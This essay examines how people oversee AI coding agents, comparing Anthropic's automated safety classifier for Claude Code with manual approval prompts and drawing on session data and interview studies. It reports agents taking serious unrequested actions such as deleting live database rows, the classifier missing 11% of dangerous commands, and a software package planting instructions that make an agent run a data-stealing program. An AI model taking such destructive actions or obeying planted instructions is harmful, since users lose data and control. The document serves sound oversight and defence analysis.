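In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a programmer who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed set of changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. She knows what she meant, so asking her could provide information the software lacks.

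Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the flagged sessions under automated review and 6.3% of those under manual approval.

This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody randomly assigned users to a type of review. People who chose automated review may have been more experienced or done safer work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. Suppose equal numbers of people used each type of review, and each group had 100 sessions with serious harm. If Anthropic flagged 1,600 sessions under manual approval and 4,200 under automated review, the rates would be about 6.3% and 2.4%, even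 though the two types of review were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each group.

Willison accepts that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier. He wants more independent tests. He gives the example of a software package with instructions for the agent to download files, using a program that secretly steals data, before it runs the tests. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

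Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to *production* systems, the live systems customers depend on. For other work, it has made automated review the default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started with automated review on by 12 November 2026.

### What people know without prompts

One objection to automated review is that a person who gets no prompts may not know what the agent is doing. She might come back after an hour to a working program and never learn that the agent also changed a setting on a shared server. If the server fails the next day, she won't know to check that setting.

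The usual reply is that she wouldn't have known much more if she had clicked "yes" without reading. That is convincing for the large majority of testers who approved a clearly dangerous command, but people who do read their prompts lose some knowledge of the agent's work. Anthropic's experiment can't show how much, because it measured which commands got through, not what people knew afterwards.

People can also learn what an agent is doing in other ways. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found four forms of oversight. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, monitored it as it ran, and reviewed the results. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. A rule like that takes one decision at a calm moment and avoids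 many prompts during other work.

The developers rarely watched their agents live and relied mainly on reviewing the results. Many took shortcuts in their reviews, assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. When they worked with unfamiliar technology, some trusted the agent because they couldn't judge its work. One described their understanding of the agent's code as "very surface level". Another read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that depended on this developer knowing exactly how the code worked.

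Twelve of the 17 people worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks. People who leave an agent running for hours may have more reason to watch it.

### How experienced users oversee agents

In its February 2026 data, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

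Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but users who get no prompts can object only by interrupting, so they might interrupt more even if they watch no more closely than before. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. About a third of all interruptions were to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase as small. Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews also provide little evidence that experienced developers monitor their agents closely.

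Agents can also decide when to ask. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. When it stopped itself, it offered a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asked for approval 11% of the time. Choosing between approaches may be a better use of a person's time than answering another permission prompt, because the choice depends on what she wants. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong time.

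Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action. It sells agents, so it benefits from fewer restrictions, but the research on repeated prompts supports the same conclusion for routine work. The research doesn't support removing approval for rare, irreversible actions.

### An email, a database and a test

An agent emailing a supplier should probably write a draft that the person can edit and must approve before it is sent. The case for pausing is strong, because disclosing the company's profit margins to the supplier can't be undone, and reading one email takes little time. The evidence for using a draft instead of a yes-or-no prompt is weaker. A draft makes a wrong date easy to correct, but most physicians missed serious errors in drafts they could edit, and no published trial seems to have compared the two designs directly. With either design, the screen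 should also show the contents of the attachment. Errors in routine reminders to colleagues do less harm, so the agent could put a day's worth on one screen for a single review.

Before an agent is allowed to delete a database, someone should decide whether it needs that power at all. If it does, the evidence favours an automated check followed by a yes-or-no decision from somebody who knows the system. The prompt should state which database the agent will delete, whether customers are using it and what a backup would fail to restore. These facts should come from the system's own records, because agents sometimes mistake a shared resource for a test copy. There is strong evidence against relying on a plain prompt, but only indirect evidence for this combination, because the studies tested automated classifiers and better prompts separately. A recent backup is worth having in any case, although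 restoring it would lose whatever people had added since.

A programmer's agent may run tests dozens of times a day, and a typical test changes nothing of value. The evidence is fairly strong that the agent shouldn't ask before running them, since each needless prompt takes time and makes the next one easier to ignore. But tests run code, which could include a malicious package like the one Willison describes, so the agent should run them in an isolated environment, without live data or an open internet connection. The programmer can use the time she saves to read the tests and see what they leave out.
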